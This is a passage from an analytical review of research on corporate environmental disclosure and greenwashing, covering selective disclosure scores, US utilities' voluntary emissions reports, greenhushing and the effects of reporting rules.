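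The two halves of this result are not fully independent, because a company can earn a high-quality point or a low-quality point on each indicator but not both. A company with 12 high-quality items can therefore have at most two low-quality ones. If good performers publish more high-quality items, they will tend to have fewer low-quality ones, whatever poor performers intend. Hummel and Schlick repeated the two tests on separate random groups of companies and got similar results, but the same limit applies within each group. Their performance score also includes social matters such as staff training and the share of women in top positions, and they took its data from the companies themselves.

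Evidence from China supports the same conclusion. *Does environmental reporting reflect environmental performance?* (He and Loftus, 2014) examined listed firms in industries that a Chinese regulator had classed as environmentally sensitive. Firms with better records disclosed more, and a larger share of their disclosures were hard items. However, the study measured performance by environmental titles and awards, so it couldn't distinguish a mediocre firm from a terrible one if neither had won anything.

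Soft disclosure is therefore a better sign of greenwashing than the total amount a firm publishes. But firms can also mislead with hard figures by choosing which ones to publish. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou set out to measure this selective disclosure.

### Compulsory disclosure

A firm with contaminated land and pending lawsuits must by law report more than a firm with neither. If a researcher counts mandatory disclosures, poor performers will seem forthcoming even if they would rather disclose nothing.

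Hughes, Sander and Reier (2000), in *Do environmental disclosures in U.S. annual reports differ by environmental performance?*, separated compulsory from voluntary disclosure. They compared the ten companies that *Fortune* magazine had named leaders in environmental performance with the ten it had named laggards. The laggards made significantly more compulsory disclosures, but the groups differed little in what they volunteered. With only 20 companies, a modest difference in voluntary disclosure could easily have gone unnoticed.

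Clarkson and colleagues avoided the problem by counting only voluntary items. Cho and Patten avoided part of it by leaving out disclosures about litigation, and still found that poor performers disclosed more. Compulsory items therefore probably can't explain all of the conflict between the findings.

Compulsory disclosure is also partly voluntary where enforcement is weak, because firms still have some choice about what to publish. Hummel and Schlick cite research from France and Spain which found that companies often failed to comply with rules on sustainability reporting. They suggest that researchers use the European Union's 2014 directive on sustainability reporting to compare firms' disclosure before and after it became compulsory.

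### How to measure a polluter

Researchers can rank the same firms differently depending on how they scale emissions. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic waste produced | 10,000 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| Waste recycled | 9,000 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Waste released | 1,000 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Sales | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Waste released per $1 billion of sales | 100 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
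| Share of waste recycled | 90% | 50% |

The large firm releases five times as much waste, but it releases less relative to its sales and recycles a larger share. Large firms also tend to disclose more. A researcher who uses total releases would therefore conclude that the worse performer discloses more, and one who uses either ratio would conclude the opposite. Adjusting for firm size, as Patten did, reduces this problem. *Environmentally sensitive disclosures and financial performance in a European setting* (Dragomir, 2010) found an association between a polluter's size and its disclosure among 60 of the largest industrial groups in the European Union.

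*The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (2024), a review with the same main title as Patten's paper, reports a similar pattern across the literature. Researchers tend to find that good performers disclose more when they measure something good about a firm, and that poor performers disclose more when they measure harm. Those who combine the two get mixed results. These results can all be true because firms that score high on the good measures also tend to score high on the harmful ones. The review concludes that performance predicts disclosure only to the extent that it reflects how visible a firm is.

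Delmas and Blass (2010), in *Measuring corporate environmental performance*, found that among 15 chemical companies, those with the most advanced reporting and environmental management also tended to have higher toxic releases and worse legal compliance. Whether such a company counts as a good or poor performer depends on which of these measures a researcher uses.

Whether a study measures something good or something harmful is unlikely, on its own, to explain every disagreement, however. Al-Tuwaijri and co-authors used the share of toxic waste that a firm recycled and found that good performers disclosed more. Ling, in a 2007 study of 74 US firms that Cho and colleagues describe, used the share that a firm disposed of and found that poor performers disclosed more. Both results fit the review's pattern, but a firm that recycles a larger share of its waste should dispose of a smaller share,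 so it should count as a good performer on both measures.

Raters may rely partly on what companies publish, so a researcher who compares ratings with disclosure may be partly comparing disclosure with itself. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in 2009 that KLD's lists of environmental strengths did not accurately predict pollution or legal violations, though its ratings were better at identifying poor performers. Cho, Guidry and co-authors found in 2012 that companies with worse environmental performance were more likely to belong to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which is meant for leaders in the field. Hummel and Schlick used membership of that index as an alternative measure of good performance, so the similar results they got with it add little support to their findings.

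### Which industries

Patten found a stronger relation between pollution and disclosure outside the environmentally sensitive industries than inside them. He reasoned that when a firm under little public pressure performs badly, the pressure rises and the firm discloses more in response. Firms in the oil or steel industry are already under pressure, whatever their individual records. Clarkson and colleagues sampled only the five most polluting industries, so they left out the firms for which legitimacy theory had its strongest support.

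This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but not all of the conflicting findings. In 2011, Clarkson and two co-authors studied 51 Australian mining and manufacturing firms and found that those with worse pollution records disclosed more.

### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. Cho and colleagues converted the results of 16 studies into correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and gave larger samples more weight. *The relationship between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Doan and Sassen, 2020) and *A meta-analytical study of cultural conditions* (Ali, Wilson and Saeed, 2024) each pooled more studies. Each of the three meta-analyses reached a different answer.

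| Meta-analysis | Studies | Amount of data | Average relation between good performance and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 16 | 2,672 companies | None (0.013) |
| Doan and Sassen | 62 | 251 results, 56,387 observations | Weak and negative |
| Ali and colleagues | 43 | 100 results | Positive |

The average relation between performance and disclosure is zero, but the results in Cho and colleagues' data varied 5.6 times as much as chance alone would produce. This suggests that the relation is positive in some settings and negative in others. A supplementary calculation in their paper attributes all the variation to chance, but this is hard to reconcile with their main test.

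Cho and colleagues tested whether country, industry, choice of measure or the decade of the data explained the variation, and found that only the decade did. But they had just sixteen studies, which is few for such a test. Doan and Sassen had almost four times as many and found that measurement methods did affect the results. Ali and colleagues found differences between cultures, with a stronger positive relation in countries that score high on long-term orientation. If the answer depends this much on method and place, the average mostly reflects which studies a team included.

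An average correlation can also miss a curved relation. In another 2011 paper, on 363 US firms, Dawkins and Fraas found that both good and poor performers disclosed more about climate change than average ones. Meng and co-authors found the same U shape among 533 listed Chinese firms in 2014. A researcher who fitted only a straight line to a symmetrical U would find no relation. Lyon and Maxwell's model also implies, for different reasons, that the relation should not run in the same direction for all firms.

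### Who discloses, and why

Most of these studies are cross-sectional, comparing different firms over the same period. They can show which firms disclose more, but several motives can produce the same pattern.

Hummel and Schlick's results fit two explanations. Firms may choose their disclosures strategically, with poor performers publishing soft claims to hide their emissions and good performers publishing hard figures to impress investors. Alternatively, poor performers may never have measured their emissions, while good performers may have hard figures because they needed them to cut their pollution.

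Disclosure can also affect performance, if publishing bad figures embarrasses a firm into improving. Ali and colleagues note that most of the studies they pooled did not deal with this possibility.

Researchers also disagree about which other factors to adjust for. According to Cho and colleagues, researchers who find that good performers disclose more have mostly adjusted for financial characteristics and left out media coverage. In 2012, Guidry and Patten added financial factors to Cho and Patten's 2007 analysis, and poor performers still disclosed more. Cho and colleagues suggest redoing Clarkson's study with media coverage in place of the financial factors. The proposed test is fair, though Charles Cho has a stake in the dispute because he co-wrote both the 2007 paper and the meta-analysis.

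Researchers can learn more about firms' motives for disclosure when the pressure on those firms changes. In 1992, Patten studied the rise in environmental disclosure by oil companies other than Exxon after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. He found that the increase was related to a company's size and to whether it part-owned Alyeska, the consortium that ran the Alaskan pipeline. The spill had drawn attention to these companies without changing their pollution records, so comparing their pollution with their disclosure in a single year would not have shown why they disclosed more.

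## Selective disclosure in 4,750 firms across 45 countries

Most researchers who compared disclosure with pollution records counted how much each firm disclosed. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou asked whether the figures a firm publishes cover the worst of its environmental damage or only the minor parts. They found in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* that more damaging firms disclose less selectively. This is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of a greenwasher, but the result depends heavily on how they estimated damage and scored disclosure.

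The article appeared in *Organization Science* in 2016, but the coefficients below come from a 2014 manuscript. The published abstract gives the same sample and main conclusion, though revisions may have changed the figures slightly.

### The two ratios

The score is the share of relevant indicators (such as water use or emissions of a particular pollutant) for which a firm publishes figures, minus the share of its total environmental damage that the disclosed indicators account for.

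Marquis, Toffel and Zhou give the example of a railway company with 27 relevant pollutants. It publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%, so it looks very open. But those 22 account for only 51% of the damage it causes. The five it left out, which might include ammonia and methane, cause the other 49%. Its selective disclosure score is the difference between the first two proportions, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

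| What the firm publishes | Share of indicators | Share of damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway: 22 of 27 indicators | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 99 minor indicators out of 100, but not the one that does nearly all the damage | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Only the one that does nearly all the damage | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only numbers for a firm's worldwide operations count toward the score. A company that admits to releasing arsenic into rivers but doesn't say how much gets no credit for the admission. Slogans, images and vague promises don't affect the score.

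### Estimating the damage

The data came from Trucost, a company that sells estimates of firms' environmental impact. Trucost divides a firm's revenue among 464 industries. It then multiplies the revenue from each industry by that industry's typical emissions and resource use per dollar, which it takes largely from public pollution registers. It puts a price on each tonne, such as $31 for a tonne of greenhouse gas, and adds up the costs to get the firm's environmental damage in dollars. The same prices determine how much each indicator counts in the second ratio.

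The sample has 15,037 yearly observations from 2004 to 2007. American and British firms make up 43% of the sample. Environmental reporting was spreading quickly in this period. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012), an earlier version of the study, cites figures from the accounting firm KPMG showing that fewer than half of the world's 250 largest companies issued sustainability reports in 2004, and more than 80% did by 2008.

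Firms in the same country share laws, newspapers and activists, so 1,283 American companies don't provide 1,283 independent pieces of evidence about American institutions. The researchers therefore used a model that groups firms by country, gives each country its own baseline and allows for similarities among its firms. They also adjusted for industry, year, sales, profitability, reputation and country characteristics such as income, corruption and press freedom. The data cover four years, but the model mostly compares different firms and doesn't isolate what happens when one firm becomes cleaner or dirtier.

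### Results

The table shows how the score changes with each factor. A negative number means less selective disclosure. The first four rows show the change for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms or countries typically differ. For environmental damage, one standard deviation is roughly an eightfold difference in cost.

| Factor | Change in score | Effect on the link between damage and less selective disclosure |
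|---|---|---|
| More environmental damage | −0.101 | – |
| More environmental groups per person in the home country | None detected | Stronger |
| Stronger civil liberties and political rights in the home country | None detected | Stronger |
| Home country more globalised | −0.105 | Stronger |
| Shares listed on a foreign exchange | −0.027 | Not tested in the manuscript |
| All sales abroad, compared with none | −0.019 (p = 0.06) | Not tested in the manuscript |

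The change for environmental damage is nearly half the standard deviation of scores in the sample (0.23), a large effect for this kind of study. The 2012 version, which used 4,484 firms, 38 countries and a simpler regression, produced almost the same estimate.

### The scrutiny explanation

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou considered two opposing predictions. Under voluntary disclosure theory, poor performers have the most to hide and so should disclose most selectively. But activists and journalists watch environmentally damaging firms more closely, and the risk of exposure, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model, gives those firms a reason not to hide their worst figures. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou favoured the second prediction, and *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, their summary for general readers, concludes that scrutiny outweighs the temptation to improve a bad reputation through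 selective disclosure.

They had no direct measure of scrutiny, such as the number of campaigns or news stories about each firm, so they assumed that more damaging firms attract more of it. Some of the evidence they cite for this is unclear. According to the 2014 manuscript, oil companies with poor ratings for social responsibility attracted more attention when they had spills. In the 2012 version, Marquis and Toffel describe the same research as finding that companies with very good ratings also attracted more coverage than those in the middle. If journalists watch the best firms as well as the worst, scrutiny alone doesn't explain why selectivity falls steadily as damage rises.

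The country results partly test whether activists are the main reason damaging firms disclose less selectively. If they were, the pattern should be much weaker where there are few activists, but it is only slightly weaker. In a country with an average density of environmental groups, one standard deviation of extra damage goes with a selective disclosure score 0.103 lower. The model's coefficients imply a figure of 0.087 for a country with no such groups, so about five-sixths of the relation remains. At the very bottom of the civil liberties scale, about three-fifths remains. Foreign campaigners, regulators and investors could account for some of this, since a multinational answers to people outside its home country. But something other than scrutiny could also be producing the pattern.

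### What counts as a damaging firm

Trucost's method, as the manuscript describes it, estimates damage from a firm's revenue and its mix of industries. Two refiners with the same sales and mix of businesses would get the same figure, even if one had modern equipment and the other leaked constantly. The study therefore compares firms in more harmful industries with firms in less harmful ones. It can't show whether a firm that pollutes more than its direct competitors discloses more or less selectively than they do.

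This limits the conflict with Delmas and Burbano's definition. Their "brown" firm has poor environmental performance, which could mean that it does a lot of harm or that it does worse than it should. The study addresses the first meaning. A wind-turbine maker that breaks its waste permits might perform poorly in the second sense but still show little harm in Trucost's data.

The score also covers only published numbers, whereas a firm that greenwashes in Delmas and Burbano's sense can mislead with advertising. An oil company could publish its worst emissions figures in full, score zero, and still advertise itself with pictures of forests. The study also leaves out what Clarkson and colleagues call soft disclosure, which poor performers seem to favour.

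Later authors don't always make these distinctions. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites the study, along with Delmas and Burbano and one other paper, after describing a prevailing view that poor performers publicise good news and hide bad news. The citation may be only for the term "greenwashing", but a reader could easily think it supports that view, which is the opposite of what Marquis, Toffel and Zhou found.

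### The greenhouse gas problem

A firm's score depends on both what it chooses to publish and how its damage is spread across indicators. In an invented example, two firms each have 20 relevant indicators and publish only their greenhouse gas emissions.

| | Cement maker | Maker of stone worktops |
|---|---|---|
| Share of indicators published | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Greenhouse gases as a share of total damage | 0.80 | 0.30 |
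| Score | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Both firms made the same choice, yet the cement maker looks far less selective. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou point out that a steel or cement producer can get a low score by publishing only its greenhouse gas emissions. They regard this as reasonable because the firm has disclosed its most damaging impact. But it is a problem for the scrutiny explanation, because if energy-intensive businesses do more total damage and greenhouse gases make up a larger share of that damage, damaging firms will get lower scores even when nobody is watching them.

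Firms also had reasons to report greenhouse gases first. The Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, was coming into force, and companies in many countries had to report these emissions or expected that they would have to. The researchers adjusted for whether each firm's home country had ratified the treaty. This accounts for average differences between countries, but a carbon figure still covers more of a cement maker's damage than a worktop maker's. Adjusting for industry helps more, but the categories are broad enough to put cement and stone products together, so the model would still treat the two invented firms as evidence that damage reduces selectivity.

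It is hard to say how much of the main result this explains. Researchers could drop greenhouse gases from both ratios and check whether damaging firms still disclose less selectively. A better test would use measured emissions from individual plants to compare firms in the same narrow industry.

### Scores below zero

The average score in the sample was −0.10, so the typical firm, unlike the railway in the example, published figures covering a larger share of its damage than of its indicators. Scores ranged from −0.94 to 0.63, and the firms with positive scores did disclose in the misleading direction.

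The least damaging firms in the sample are about one standard deviation cleaner than average. Adding 0.10 to the average score gives them a predicted score of about zero, the same as a firm that publishes everything or nothing. More damaging firms have predicted scores below zero. The main finding is therefore that as damage rises, firms increasingly favour their largest impacts in the figures they publish. It doesn't show that clean firms typically mislead people with selective figures.

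Below zero, a lower score doesn't clearly mean more honest disclosure either. A firm that publishes its worst figure and hides nineteen others gets a lower score than one that publishes all twenty. A firm that publishes nothing scores zero, which counts as more selective than the average firm in the sample. If clean firms are more likely to publish nothing, that alone could produce part of the relation. The manuscript reports that leaving out firms that publish nothing made almost no difference, which is reassuring. But the footnote describing this check mentions a "hypothesis 3c" that exists only in the 2012 version, so the check may have used the earlier sample.

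### Activists, globalisation and foreign listings

The evidence about activists is weaker than the evidence about damage. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou measured activism by the number of local members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature per million people. These members include the Sierra Club, which campaigns, but also the National Geographic Society, and few of them are likely to spend their time auditing company reports. In the 2012 version, firms in countries with more of these groups disclosed less selectively overall. In the 2014 manuscript, only the interaction between activism and damage remained, without the direct effect. The two versions use overlapping data, so the direct effect probably depends on the choice of model.

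The theory also changed. In 2012, Marquis and Toffel argued that damaging firms would restrain themselves even where scrutiny was low, and that home-country activism would matter mainly for large, well-known firms. By 2014, the hypothesis was that activism would matter especially for damaging firms. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers had already analysed much of the data when they proposed the second, so their results are weaker evidence for it than confirmation on new data would be.

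The effect of globalisation looks as large as that of damage, but partly because of how the researchers handled missing data. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Bermuda had no value on the globalisation index, so the researchers entered zero for them and added a marker to the model to keep the zeros from biasing the estimate. The zeros still inflate the index's standard deviation. Calculated from the manuscript's summary statistics, the standard deviation among countries with real values is about half as large, so the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase shrinks to roughly a fifth of a standard deviation in the score. Under another method of handling the missing values, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

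Firms listed on a foreign stock exchange had an average score of −0.106, compared with −0.051 for other firms. Both groups leaned towards publishing their more serious impacts, and the firms listed abroad did so more. The manuscript describes firms without a foreign listing as disclosing selectively nearly twice as much, but a ratio of negative scores can't show that, just as −5°C isn't twice as warm as −10°C. The gap between the averages, 0.055, is also about twice the 0.027 in the regression table, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

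Marquis, Toffel and Zhou argue that foreign listing exposes managers to stricter financial reporting, which makes them more open about the environment too. But companies that already favour openness may be more willing to list abroad. Marquis and Toffel controlled for foreign listing for this reason in 2012, two years before the manuscript presented it as a deterrent to selective disclosure. Comparing the same companies before and after they listed abroad would help to separate the two explanations. The result for foreign sales is even weaker, because the data were missing for almost two-thirds of the observations.

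## Overstatement and understatement in voluntary reports

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou estimated each firm's environmental damage from its revenue, so they couldn't compare a firm's claims with its actual emissions. Researchers can make that comparison for American electric utilities. From the mid-1990s, many utilities reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary federal registry, and they also had to file records of the fuel they burned. Some overstated their cuts, and others understated them.

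### The 1605(b) registry

The US Department of Energy ran the registry under section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992. Participating companies could expect good publicity and better relations with regulators, and could hope for credit for early cuts if the government later limited emissions. The department kept the rules loose to attract as many companies as possible.

The most useful freedom companies had was to report on a single project instead of the whole business. A hypothetical utility could truthfully report a cut from one project while its total emissions rose.

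| | Change in yearly emissions |
|---|---|
| A gas unit replaces an old coal boiler | −200,000 tonnes |
| Other plants burn more coal to meet rising demand | +500,000 tonnes |
| Whole company | +300,000 tonnes |
| Reduction the company reports | 200,000 tonnes |

Companies also chose their own baselines. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), they could use any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical level of emissions. With a hypothetical baseline, a utility could build a gas plant and claim a reduction because it might have built a coal plant instead.

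The fuel records, which utilities file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, are much harder to manipulate. A company officer must sign them, an independent accountant must certify them, and false figures can bring significant penalties. In those years power plants had no practical way to capture carbon dioxide, so researchers could calculate emissions from the type and amount of fuel. The type matters because coal contains about 1.8 times as much carbon as natural gas for the same energy.

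### Who joined the registry

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions utilities reported with their emissions. As a group, participants in the registry reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas utilities that stayed out cut their emissions. In a 2007 version of the study, 323 of the 550 reports came from utilities whose emissions had increased. Thomas Lyon told the University of Michigan that the companies were not lying, but taking advantage of lax reporting rules. This is close to selective disclosure, which is how Lyon and Maxwell, who wrote the disclosure model together, define greenwashing.

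The participants tended to be large and to face growing demand, while non-participants were smaller and growing slowly if at all. A utility that generates more power usually burns more fuel, even if it pollutes less per unit, so an increase in its total emissions does not necessarily mean it is getting worse at producing electricity cleanly. Kim and Lyon found that joining the registry had no significant effect on how a utility's carbon intensity (its emissions per unit of electricity) changed over time. The participants therefore fit the description of heavy polluters that present themselves as green if "heavy" refers to total emissions, but much less clearly if it refers to carbon intensity.

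Pressure from environmental groups made utilities less likely to join, which Kim and Lyon take as a sign that the groups saw the registry as greenwash. The result also fits Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that the threat of punishment makes some firms go silent. But the 2007 version of the paper reported that participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups. The published result should carry more weight, but the reversal suggests that the result depends on how the researchers analysed the data.

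### Overstaters and understaters

The accuracy of participants' reports varied widely. In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon (2015) asked why some participants overstated their reductions and others understated them (brownwashing). The figures below come from the working paper version (Kim and Lyon, 2014), which covers 54 investor-owned utilities from 1995 to 2003, with 396 yearly observations.

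For each utility and year, the researchers subtracted the actual reduction from the reported reduction and divided the difference by the reported reduction. The examples are invented.

| Reported reduction | Actual reduction | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | +50% (overstatement) |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | −100% (understatement) |
| 100 | −100 (emissions rose) | +200% (overstatement) |

The measure gives more weight to understatement than to overstatement. A utility that reports twice its real reduction scores +50%, while one that reports half of it scores −100%.

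The median gap was 5.5% and the average was 2.5%, and many reports were close to accurate. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier study. A utility that reports a cut while its emissions rise scores above 100%, so if most reports were like this, the median would also be above 100%. The later study uses fewer reports and counts only reductions at sources the utility owned, and it may also use a different baseline for actual emissions. It is better evidence of what affects the gap than of the gap's usual size.

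Kim and Lyon used firm fixed effects, which compare each utility with itself in other years. Permanent differences between companies, such as an unusually honest culture, therefore can't explain the results. The table converts their main coefficients into changes of a realistic size. A positive number means a shift towards overstatement.

| Change in the utility's circumstances | Change in the gap (percentage points) |
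|---|---|
| Output growth is 10 percentage points higher | +2.4 |
| All the states it serves deregulate electricity sales | −13.4 |
| Profit falls by $100 million in a deregulated market | −1.6 |
| Profit falls by $100 million in a regulated market | +1.1 |

Growth has a small effect. A rise in growth of one standard deviation (17 percentage points) moves the gap by only 4 points, while the gap's own standard deviation is about 54 points. Deregulation has a larger effect, about a quarter of the gap's standard deviation.

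### The audience that matters most

Kim and Lyon attribute these results to differences in whose opinion matters most to a utility at the time. A growing utility needs permits for new and modified plants. Earlier research found that regulators grant permits more readily to companies that have taken voluntary environmental action, and inspect those companies less often. A growing utility therefore has a reason to look as green as possible.

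Shareholders may react differently. Under traditional regulation, the state allowed a utility a fair return on its investments, so shareholders had little reason to worry about the cost of environmental projects. Deregulation removed that protection, and low profits made investors even more watchful. Kim and Lyon cite Jacobs and co-authors, who found in 2010 that share prices fell by almost 1% on average when companies announced voluntary emissions cuts. A manager who expects that reaction may play down the cuts. In the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, Lyon says companies communicate according to who is watching them most closely.

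If this is right, outside scrutiny should reduce both kinds of error, because a regulator or an activist can object to a report that is wrong in either direction. Kim and Lyon measured scrutiny in three ways: by Sierra Club membership, by how often the state took environmental enforcement action, and by how its members of Congress voted on the environment. All three weakened the link between growth and overstatement. In a state with no Sierra Club members, 10 points of extra growth would add 6.3 points to the gap. At the average membership of 1.7 per thousand people, it would add 2.3 points, and at about 2.7 per thousand the link disappears. (Kim and Lyon describe the first effect as 63.2% more greenwashing for a one percent increase in growth. But their summary statistics show growth recorded as a fraction, so 63.2 is the effect of output doubling.)

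The evidence that scrutiny also reduces understatement is weaker. Two of the three results are significant only at the 10% level, and the estimates vary widely between models. In the simpler model, a $100 million fall in profit changes the gap by 1.6 points in a deregulated market. When the model includes Sierra Club membership, the same fall changes it by more than 12 points in a state with average membership.

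### Did the reports change, or only the emissions?

A simpler explanation for the growth result is that a growing utility burns more fuel, so its actual reduction shrinks or turns into an increase. If it keeps reporting the same projects, its overstatement grows without any manager trying to impress a regulator. Kim and Lyon adjusted for the yearly change in emissions, which should remove part of this effect, but the result for one of their control variables suggests that some of it remains. When a utility used 10 percentage points more of its generating capacity, the gap widened by 14 points, several times the effect of 10 points of extra growth. Running existing plants harder burns more fuel but doesn't necessarily require new permits.

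Kim and Lyon also tested growth relative to other utilities. They expected it to matter less than absolute growth, because only absolute growth brings more dealings with regulators, and most of their relative measures were not significant. But absolute growth wasn't significant either in the version of the model they used for this check, so the results don't show that it matters more than relative growth.

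Understatement could arise in a similar way. Suppose a utility sells a coal plant after deregulation and its fuel use drops. If it doesn't report the sale as a reduction, it will appear to understate its progress, but it may not have thought of the sale as an environmental achievement.

Researchers could distinguish the explanations by analysing reported and actual reductions separately. If utilities adapt their message to their audience, reported reductions should rise when the utilities grow and fall when their market is deregulated. If only actual reductions change, the result is better evidence about fuel use than about motives.

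Kim and Lyon found no significant difference between project-level and company-level reporting, which suggests that the freedom to report on single projects does not explain much of the gap. Companies could choose their baselines under either method. In 2006 the department began to require company-wide figures, and the registry closed in 2011 after budget cuts.

### Silence about real achievements

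Some firms go further than understatement and say nothing, a practice called greenhushing. Lyon and Maxwell quote a respondent to a 2005 survey, who said of the company's good works, "We don't want to go out thumping our chests". Modesty is one reason, but firms may also fear that a green claim will draw attention to their failings.

*Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2017) applies this idea to certification, arguing that some firms don't disclose certificates they have earned, to avoid looking hypocritical. Certification is a useful case because an outside body has decided that the firm met a standard, so researchers don't have to take the firm's word for it. But a certificate may cover only a small part of a firm's impact, so a certified firm can still have a visible problem elsewhere, such as a recent spill or fine. If fear of looking hypocritical explains the silence, it should be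 most common among these firms. Firms that see no commercial value in the certificate should be silent whatever their record.

*Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016) uses unusually detailed evidence of what firms did, drawn from the audits of 31 small hotels, guesthouses and holiday cottages in England's Peak District National Park. All held the same environmental certificate. To obtain it, each business described its practices in writing, an auditor visited to check them, and an independent panel decided whether to award the certificate. The audits contained 1,389 statements about sustainability, but the businesses' websites repeated only 407 of them, about 30%.

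The websites also gave more attention to customer benefits, and only one mentioned climate change. In interviews, owners said that customers think environmentally friendly cleaning products work less well. One said that guests who pay a lot can't be asked to practise sustainability during their stay, and that the business doesn't discuss carbon footprints, for example. Font and colleagues also think that owners want to protect themselves from cynical customers who might see a green claim as hypocrisy. Font (2024), in *The impact of the Green Claims Directive for sustainable hospitality*, adds that companies fear criticism from both green and anti-green customers.

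Not all of the missing 70% is deliberate silence. Businesses are asked to list every practice in an audit, but they use their websites to sell rooms, and most guests don't need to know how a cottage manages its waste. The count also gives a minor habit the same weight as a major investment. The evidence of intent comes mainly from eight interviews. The sample is unusual because many businesses left the scheme when the park authority stopped paying for it. Those that stayed were probably the most committed, so they had more practices to leave out than a typical hotel.

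These businesses kept quiet about harm as well as good practice. Most had developed from farms, but only one mentioned methane from cows. None marketed itself to domestic tourists as a way to reduce travel emissions, and some were proud of attracting guests from abroad. A website can therefore both understate a business's efforts and omit its largest impacts. In Lyon and Montgomery's terms, whether it misleads people depends on what readers conclude about the business as a whole.

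### Progress or retreat

The Conversation's *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* (2025) warns that silence could be as dangerous as greenwashing, because it weakens public discussion and wastes companies' chance to influence others. This assumes that quiet companies have achievements to share. A company may also go quiet because it has cut its environmental budget or dropped a climate target.

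Surveys are a poor way to distinguish companies that keep quiet about their environmental work from those that have abandoned it. BusinessGreen's *'Greenhushing'* reports that, in research for the environmental charity Earthwatch, nearly a quarter of medium and large British businesses admitted to doing more for the environment than they communicated. But this admission is flattering, and a manager whose company has abandoned its plans would probably prefer to call the silence greenhushing. Earthwatch also has an interest in persuading companies to talk about the environment.

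Outside analysts can estimate understatement without relying on managers' answers. Connected Impact, a market research firm cited in Strategic CSR's *Greenhushing* (2025), judged that 63 of the 100 largest listed UK companies under-promoted their environmental work in 2024, along with 67 major American firms. Its UK figure is far higher than Earthwatch's, but the two cover different companies and measure different things. Such counts also depend on how well the analyst measures environmental work.

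Many commentators now blame politics for the silence, especially in the United States, where opposition to ESG has grown. Strategic CSR suggests that Walmart doesn't advertise its work on sustainable supply chains for an older reason, which is that shoppers assume green products cost more, whereas companies now seem to be worried about the government. Cherepanova (2025), in *Strategic Silence or Ethical Evasion?*, and Uldam, in *Sustainability in the age of disinformation*, also connect silence with political backlash. This explanation is plausible and resembles Kim and Lyon's account of utilities that played down their cuts when shareholders became the more important audience. But these are commentaries, and they don't establish whether companies reduced only their talk or their environmental work as well.

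To find out, researchers would need to track what companies said and did before and after the opposition grew. They could compare companies that depend heavily on business in hostile states with similar companies that don't.

| Public claims | Environmental work | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Continues as before | Greenhushing |
| Fall | Falls too | Retreat |
| Continue as before | Falls | Growing overstatement |

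Emissions alone would be slow to reflect changes in a company's environmental work. A wind farm that a company paid for in 2022 may keep lowering the company's emissions for years after the company stops investing, so a company that has cut back could look like one that is making progress without publicizing it. Researchers would also need figures on new spending, which companies can withhold more easily than figures on a power plant's fuel use.

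## Rule changes and the effect of weak regulation

If weak regulation is the most important driver of greenwashing, as Delmas and Burbano argue, firms should mislead people less when the rules become stricter. Researchers have tested this by following firms through changes in the law, with mixed results. In Europe, firms' disclosure moved closer to their performance after governments made reporting compulsory. In China, firms greenwashed more in the short run after the government introduced air-quality monitoring with little enforcement. None of these researchers compared regulation with other drivers, so their results can't show that weak regulation is the main one.

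### Counting enforcement cases

Delmas and Burbano relied on the record of the US Federal Trade Commission, which brought only 42 environmental cases from 1990 to 2009. This shows that firms had little to fear from the agency, but not that they greenwashed more as a result. The number of cases depends on how many firms mislead people, how many of them the agency catches, and how many it decides to charge. An agency could bring no cases because advertisers were honest or because it wasn't looking for violations.

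The timing also fits the claim poorly. According to figures that Delmas and Burbano cite, green advertising nearly tripled in the few years after 2006, but enforcement had already been at zero since 2000. Demand, however, was changing, as US assets managed under socially responsible strategies grew from $639 billion in 1995 to $3.07 trillion at the start of 2010. Weak enforcement may have let firms exploit that demand dishonestly, but it can't explain the rise in green advertising on its own.

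Natural experiments provide better evidence. The main ones measure different outcomes.

| New rule | Firms compared | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK carbon reporting, 2013 | UK listed firms and listed firms in other EU countries | 2009–2018 | Emissions fell by about 8% |
| EU non-financial reporting directive, passed in 2014 | Large EU listed firms and matched US firms | About 2010–2020 | Gap between disclosure and performance narrowed |
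| Compulsory ESG reporting in 27 countries | Firms there and in 26 countries without such rules | 2007–2021 | Accusations of misleading communication rose by about 1.1 percentage points |
| China's air-quality monitoring network | Chinese listed firms, as the network expanded | 2009–2020 | Greenwashing rose in the short run |

Most of these rules make firms publish information, and none directly restricts what a firm may claim in its advertising. Delmas and Burbano argue that compulsory, audited disclosure would make greenwashing harder even if greenwashing stayed legal, because investors and campaigners could compare a firm's claims with reliable figures. The experiments are therefore a better test of this argument than of the effect of a ban on misleading claims.

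### Compulsory carbon reporting

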